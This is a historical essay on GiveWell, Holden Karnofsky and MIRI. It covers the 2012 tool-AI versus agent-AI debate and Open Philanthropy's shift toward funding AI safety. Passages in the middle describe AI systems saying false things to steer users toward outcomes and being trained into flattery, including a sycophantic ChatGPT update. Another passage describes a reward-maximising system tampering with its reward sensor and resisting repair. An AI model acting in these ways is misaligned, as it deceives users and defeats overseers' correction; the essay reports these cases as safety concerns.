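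Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computers. One reader of *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), however, thought the problem was in the program. The reader argued that a system that picks whichever answer will have the best consequences does more than predict, because giving an answer is an action.

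### The case against the institute

By 2012 GiveWell had opened GiveWell Labs, which could consider any charity, so the institute was now within its scope. That May, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still did not recommend the institute. GiveWell supported the decision, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built its AGI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the machine's goals were Friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Cryptographers still find flaws in systems that were proved secure, even after decades of practice. The institute's proof might cover the wrong values, or the machine might have a mistaken picture of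 the world that came to light only after the machine had made large changes to it. Complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and this plan allowed no trial run.

He then accused the institute of neglecting a safer design, the tool AI, which works out which action would best achieve a goal and displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent AI would carry out the action itself. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could list its candidate answers with a score for each instead of speaking one aloud. He argued that a tool would have no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone, and that it could help people design a safe agent and test the agent's goals before switching it on. He thought the institute simply assumed that any AGI would be an agent.

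Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was too specific, because its work mattered only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before narrower AI had changed the world and the study of AGI beyond recognition. He thought there was an over 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had any, it would make human extinction more likely.

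Karnofsky's criticisms of the organization were easier for outsiders to check. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but Karnofsky could find no statement from either endorsing its specific views, and he suspected that both disagreed with them. The institute had set few goals that anyone could hold it to, apart from basic ones such as designing a new website. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he wrote that good essays about basketball do not prove that their author can play. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22 percent of that year's $541,080 budget, and Karnofsky had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

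Karnofsky again rejected Pascal's Mugging and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too. They thought the institute had a substantial chance of making a difference, so Karnofsky's formula for discounting wild estimates could not settle the argument. He called reducing extinction risks a promising cause for donors, but advised those committed to it to set money aside for future grants instead of giving to the institute. He thought withholding money would give the institute a reason to improve.

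### What the institute defended and what it conceded

Muehlhauser read a draft of the post and said he generally agreed that its complaints either were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or were incorrect but had not been clearly answered in the institute's published writing. Karnofsky promised to read an official response of up to 50,000 words, and the institute sent him fewer than 14,000.

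In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that telling a machine only to make suggestions was "just more English," which someone would still have to turn into mathematics. An AGI could not examine every possible action, just as Google Maps does not examine every route, so it would have to invent promising plans, which might take original research. Mathematicians and programmers, for example, needed 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new methods because the brain's ordinary way of planning was not good enough.

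The user would then have to understand the plan. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. Programmers might tell an AGI to give explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will soon die. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the programmers reward good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, the system may say false things that lead the user toward whatever it counts as good.

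Yudkowsky also denied that most software works as a tool. He noted that cars apply stability control and trading programs buy shares without a person's approval. He argued that any design would require specialists who could see what the mathematics would really do, and the institute wanted to hire such people. He also questioned the 90 percent chance of catastrophe, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance what 100 careful experts would miss. The question was fair, since Karnofsky had spent the previous year warning donors about rough estimates. But the two men agreed that the task was extremely hard. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with most of the goals that look sensible at first would kill everyone, even if those goals were proven to be stable.

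In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. He suggested that a program could calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would then adjust the goal until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory data, so nobody could read its model of the world or give it a goal about anything beyond that data. He added that even a better system would need a way to select which effects to report, such as whether to mention that a plan to save someone's grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection. Karnofsky answered that programmers regularly overcame such difficulties by building good interfaces and testing, faster than they could have proved anything in advance, but neither man persuaded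 the other.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) conceded much of the criticism of the institute. He agreed that its arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements, and that its leaders, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. But he did not accept wealth and prizes as the measure of rationality, and he defended the time that staff had spent on essays and conferences. He said the institute could not form a research team without a few million dollars a year and enough talented mathematicians who cared about the problem. He also denied that it was betting on one scenario, and said it wanted experts who could judge which research would matter as AI developed. Karnofsky responded that a broader mission gave donors fewer specific results to judge, and so called for a more impressive team.

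In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and a list of the research problems it was working on. Three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts, and it had won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. Yudkowsky wrote that these improvements had depended on more funding. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of them came straight out of a beginner's guide to nonprofits and that the institute had lacked "general rationality."

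Karnofsky's post cannot have caused reforms that began months before it. His 2011 interview might have encouraged them, but a commenter who was helping the institute with its strategic plan that year said there were better reasons to have one than "looking good to charity evaluators."

The institute then narrowed its work. It helped launch the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organization meant to teach people to reason better, and Singularity University took over its annual conference. In its winter appeal, the Singularity Institute (2012) sought up to $230,000 for its research program, half of it from donors who had promised to match other gifts. It became MIRI in January 2013 and by that October was running research workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The staff now spent more time on the problem they had set out to solve, but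 donors still had no simple way to tell whether the research would help.

### How the tool argument has fared

Karnofsky was largely right about what would come first. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, mainly answered questions and left people to decide what to do with the answers. But Karnofsky had thought builders would probably need to understand general intelligence before they could create it. OpenAI instead trained a model on enormous amounts of text, and unlike his program, the result contains no tidy list of actions and scores for a user to inspect.

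Four months later, in March 2023, a developer released a version of Tallinn's loop called Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4 model for the next step toward a goal and then carried it out. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but companies now sell agents to ordinary customers. In July 2025 OpenAI released one within ChatGPT to paying subscribers, including those on its $20-a-month plan. It could browse the web, fill in forms and place orders. Karnofsky had expected people to let software act only once they were very confident that it was safe. He underestimated how much customers would pay for software that does a task instead of giving them a plan to read. Developers also use AI models to help build later ones, as Tallinn predicted.

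Yudkowsky's warning about systems that only talk has held up fairly well. Developers train chat assistants partly on what people approve of, which can reward flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much. His example of the burning house has held up less well. A current assistant would very likely mention the music collection, though this shows only that it can identify what people care about, not that it would act accordingly if it had power. Current commercial systems also cannot show which design would be safer in a machine far more intelligent than people.

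The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since revived the case for AI that does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. It could help with safety research, much as Karnofsky hoped a tool would, and block an agent's proposed action if the estimated risk of harm was too high. But Karnofsky expected tools to emerge from ordinary software development, whereas Bengio and his colleagues are responding to companies racing to build agents. They also treat keeping goals out of such a system as a technical problem researchers must solve, which is closer to what Yudkowsky argued in 2012.

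## Choosing causes: GiveWell Labs, the change of mind on AI and the separation of Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky could consider the Singularity Institute in 2012 only because GiveWell had widened its scope the year before. Until then, GiveWell had chosen its fields in advance and turned away charities outside them. It also couldn't predict how much money a recommendation would bring, so it needed charities that could use almost any sum well. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) described a new arm that would consider any giving opportunity in any field, including a single project with a fixed budget. GiveWell planned to spend about 25 percent of its research time on Labs, and donors had pledged at least $1 million for whatever Labs chose.

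GiveWell also wanted to be useful to richer donors. Karnofsky (2011) explained in *Why GiveWell Labs?* that more people gave $100 on GiveWell's advice than gave $10,000, but far fewer than 100 times as many, so the larger gifts made up most of the money. People who gave more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had none to offer them.

Karnofsky thought that a donor's choice of field might matter more than any choice within it, so he considered it dangerous to pick a field by guesswork and stay there. Even a good field could run short of opportunities as other donors funded them. He guessed that medical research for poor countries had far fewer left once the Gates Foundation started to fund the best ones. Because Labs would not commit to one field, it would lack a specialist's contacts and knowledge, which he hoped to make up for by asking people who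 had them. That was apparently not enough, because Open Philanthropy later hired specialists for many of its fields.

### Good Ventures

The rich donors were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who planned to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes through a new foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. She spent a year talking to philanthropists and their advisers, and concluded that GiveWell was closest to her foundation's values and that its research was at least as good as any foundation's.

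Karnofsky (June 2012) announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organizations would "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped. Good Ventures brought most of the money and GiveWell an established research staff, and both looked for grants to make. They kept one list of priorities and divided the work, but each still controlled its own funds and could pursue projects that didn't interest the other. Karnofsky admitted that such arrangements were unusual, perhaps because they were a bad idea. GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, partly to work more closely with the foundation.

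### From shallow investigations to deep ones

GiveWell Labs looked for promising causes before it looked for grants. A GiveWell participant in the *Flow Through Effects Conversation* called this decision provisional. Labs judged each cause by its importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (at first called "crowdedness", how little others are already doing) and tractability (how likely extra money is to achieve something).

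Staff first did shallow investigations of many causes, mostly by talking to experts, and then studied the better ones in more depth. By the fall of 2013 they were ready for "deep dives," which were meant to lead to major grants (Karnofsky, 2013, *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*).

In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), Alexander Berger applied the criteria to disasters that could change humanity's long-term course. He ranked natural disasters low. If people had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving the past 300,000 years would have been only about 4 percent (0.9³⁰). NASA was already tracking 93 percent of the asteroids large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe, and nobody knew how to stop a volcanic eruption. Nuclear weapons and climate change were dangerous, but philanthropists already spent tens of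 millions of dollars a year on the first and hundreds of millions on the second.

Berger ranked biosecurity first among the three remaining candidates. The US government had spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation working on it. He ranked research on geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, second. It received roughly $10 million a year worldwide. He put artificial intelligence third and was not sure it belonged there, since most AI researchers did not seem to worry about powerful machines acting on their own.

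### Two conversations with MIRI

Meanwhile, Karnofsky had kept arguing with the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. On October 27, 2013, he met with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, along with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford (MIRI 2014). According to MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was.

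Yudkowsky described an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces instead of pursuing human happiness. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. Steinhardt also thought that statistical methods could make an AI reliable. Yudkowsky answered that a thousand draws from a barrel are a good guide to the next draw from the same barrel, but a superintelligent machine would face conditions no test had covered. He wanted the system's goals to be explicit enough to inspect, and good behavior in the past would not reassure him.

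Karnofsky expected that people would solve many of the hardest problems later, with help from more advanced tool-like AI. Yudkowsky feared that by then there might be no time left. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it fairly easy to rally support for safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

A second conversation, on January 16, 2014, was about how to influence the far future. Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to flow-through effects, the indirect results of helping people. A child who survives malaria may grow up to teach, invent or trade, and a richer society can afford to study problems that a poorer one ignores. In an early post still on Coefficient Giving's website, he argues that development tends to improve many things in ways nobody planned. He thought the most worrying objection was that a richer and more connected world might be more exposed to a global catastrophe.

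In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky argued that people who simply did good had a much better record than people who tried to work out where history was going. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed about the record but worried that economic growth might speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on its safety, because work on abilities is easier to divide among many teams. If so, saving lives and raising incomes could make things worse in the long run, though they were much less sure of this than of their other views.

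All three rejected Pascal's Mugging, and they agreed that the case for working on existential risk depended on how neglected it was. Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" does not discuss neglectedness, and Karnofsky complained that many people cited it as if it settled the matter. He was less certain than the other two that creating a future life is worth even a tenth as much as saving a present one. They disagreed more about how much anyone can know about the future, and about AI in particular.

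Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on dangers such as bioterrorism and AI. "I mean, less than Good Ventures has," Karnofsky replied. So he was already willing to fund work on these risks months before the book that he later credited with much of his change of mind.

### How AI became a priority

GiveWell began investigating AI that month. In a note added to Berger's June post, Karnofsky wrote that he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He wanted to know whether so few people worked on it because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or because people were neglecting something useful, and he guessed the latter.

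Staff paused the investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, was planning a conference. Steinhardt and Howie Lempel attended for GiveWell. An open letter followed, which GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* described as fairly clear evidence that many kinds of experts saw real risks and thought research on them should start. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. His commitment made it harder to call the cause neglected, and in early 2015 GiveWell still ranked the cause below biosecurity. Later that year Open Philanthropy, as Labs was by then called, helped fund the institute's research grants.

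In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky made AI a major priority for 2016. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He considered the cause exceptionally important and still highly neglected, even after Musk's gift.

His main doubt had long been tractability, but he had come to think that some technical problems were ready to work on. In one that he described, a system trained to maximize a reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to repair it. Testers could miss this because the system might not discover how to do it until it was more capable and in use outside the laboratory.

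The bet that year was mostly senior staff time, since few grants were ready to make. Staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find critics, and had held 25 of these conversations when Karnofsky wrote. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected. But a few prominent researchers they suspected were skeptical had declined to talk, so the sample probably understated skepticism in the field. Most of those who did talk had not thought much about the question, which also makes their support weaker evidence.

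### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in September 2016. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has a community of experts. Since no experts endorsed MIRI, he inferred that they knew of a strong argument against it and weren't bothering to state it. His best guess was that this argument resembled his own distinction between tools and agents.

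The inference was weak even then. Experts may keep quiet because they have a decisive objection or because they have never considered the question, and Karnofsky had little evidence about which was true here. After he moved to San Francisco, he met more people who worked on AI, and they told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing it.

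In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI, but more carefully. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that Bostrom and MIRI's staff had thought about the subject as much as anyone.

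Technical developments also counted against his 2012 position. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring, so this method may make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, makes it very hard to see how a program reaches its answers. Karnofsky had known both difficulties were possible but thought them unlikely. He still saw some promise in tools.

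He decided that in future he would need less proof before concluding that an unusual idea had failed to catch on because nobody had engaged with it. That would have helped him in 2012, but a funder who reasons this way can too easily explain away the objections of experts who have examined an idea and found it unconvincing.

He also considered whether his views had changed simply because his friends had, and called this a factor, "though a relatively minor one." He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and then joined Open Philanthropy, and so heard more of the effective altruism movement's views. But he had known and liked people with these views since 2007 and had still rejected the views for years. Much of the evidence he cited, such as Russell's agreement and the open letter, came from outside that circle. Still, he learned what AI researchers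 thought partly through friends, and he wrote in 2016 that his closest technical advisers and the movement might be reinforcing his opinions.

Berger worked in the same organization as Karnofsky and applied the same criteria, but he doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He runs Coefficient Giving today, and recalls these doubts in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He now treats rapid progress as the default because AI kept improving when he expected it to slow down. The evidence of 2014 and 2015 evidently left room for judgment, and Karnofsky's friends could have affected his judgment more than he noticed. Later progress has still supported Karnofsky's choice of subject.

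### Giving without proof

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained the philosophy behind such choices. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 have the same expected value, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally good. He suspected that the best philanthropy works like venture capital, where a few huge successes make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

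Donors who want successes like these can't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts, because a project that has all three probably already has funding. Karnofsky did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He wouldn't bar friends from advising him or seeking grants, though Open Philanthropy promised to disclose such ties to decision-makers and to look for opposing views. In a talk recorded in Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2017), he called hits-based giving in some ways "the opposite philosophy from GiveWell."

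This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's earlier criticism that the Singularity Institute had few goals anyone could hold it to. He explained that he had once thought feedback loops close to necessary for doing good, but that reading history had moderated this view. Bell Labs and the US military research agency DARPA had produced great things with little competition or accountability, and thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had reached views far ahead of their time by fairly simple reasoning. But people study Bentham partly because so many of his views were later accepted. Karnofsky was aware of this selection bias and thought it did not explain everything, though he had kept no careful records of what he read.

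The lack of feedback is a serious weakness. If each grant has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 independent grants will all fail about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), so a long run of failures may not show that the funder has poor judgment. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post for the effective altruism community, offered $1,500 toward a study to count the successes.

Some of the results can be counted. In its letter, Coefficient Giving cites housing laws in New York and California that its grantees campaigned for, and corporate pledges on the treatment of farm animals. Results in AI safety are harder to measure. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program whose first group had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.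 This is good evidence that the grant helped the field grow, but nobody can yet measure how much safer the field has made people.

### Two organizations

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that GiveWell and Good Ventures wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that the work had become "something extremely different" from finding proven charities for the global poor. The Open Philanthropy Project was only a brand at that point, and its staff still worked for one partner or the other.

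*The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) reports that the legal separation took effect on June 1, 2017. GiveWell sold the project's assets, including its intellectual property, to a new company. Karnofsky stepped down as co-executive director of GiveWell, which left Hassenfeld in sole charge. GiveWell reported that Karnofsky would stay on its board, that Hassenfeld would join the new company's board, and that the two organizations would keep sharing an office and some staff for a time.

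Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it increasingly worked with donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed that year. Its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Several people have followed the same path from global poverty to AI. Berger, then on GiveWell's staff, noted in a 2014 post that Beckstead had been a GiveWell employee before working on existential risk at Oxford. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, an encyclopedia entry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, never worked for GiveWell but was one of its early donors and wrote a guest post for its blog in 2010. AI strategists including Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving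 in 2025.

### The money flows back

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total they had committed over the previous decade. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), they did so mainly because they expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from others. Spending sooner makes sense if later donors will fund the cheapest ways to save lives anyway. It also gives charities time to hire and expand so that they can use larger sums later.

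Much of the expected money depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets," which Coefficient Giving did not name. It warned that the money might never arrive.

The prospect of transformative AI was a secondary reason. If people handle it safely, it could make the world so much richer that global health needs far less charity, so a dollar would do more good now than later. Coefficient Giving also halved the return it requires from its global health grants, to what it equates to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's threshold was 6 times the benchmark, so moving money to GiveWell was expected to do more good per dollar. GiveWell's grants were also easy to scale up and had stronger feedback loops than much of what Coefficient Giving funds.

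Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion a "one-off surge." Four months later, on November 30, Otis Reid (2026) announced a larger commitment, for largely the same reasons, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. It consists of $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion.

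GiveWell will make the malaria grants itself, whereas in the past Coefficient Giving paid for grants that GiveWell recommended. Some of the money will go through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs, to a few countries where the disease is worst. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. Reid hopes that later donors will use the same channels to give much more. If they don't, the charities will have expanded to use funding that ends after 2028.
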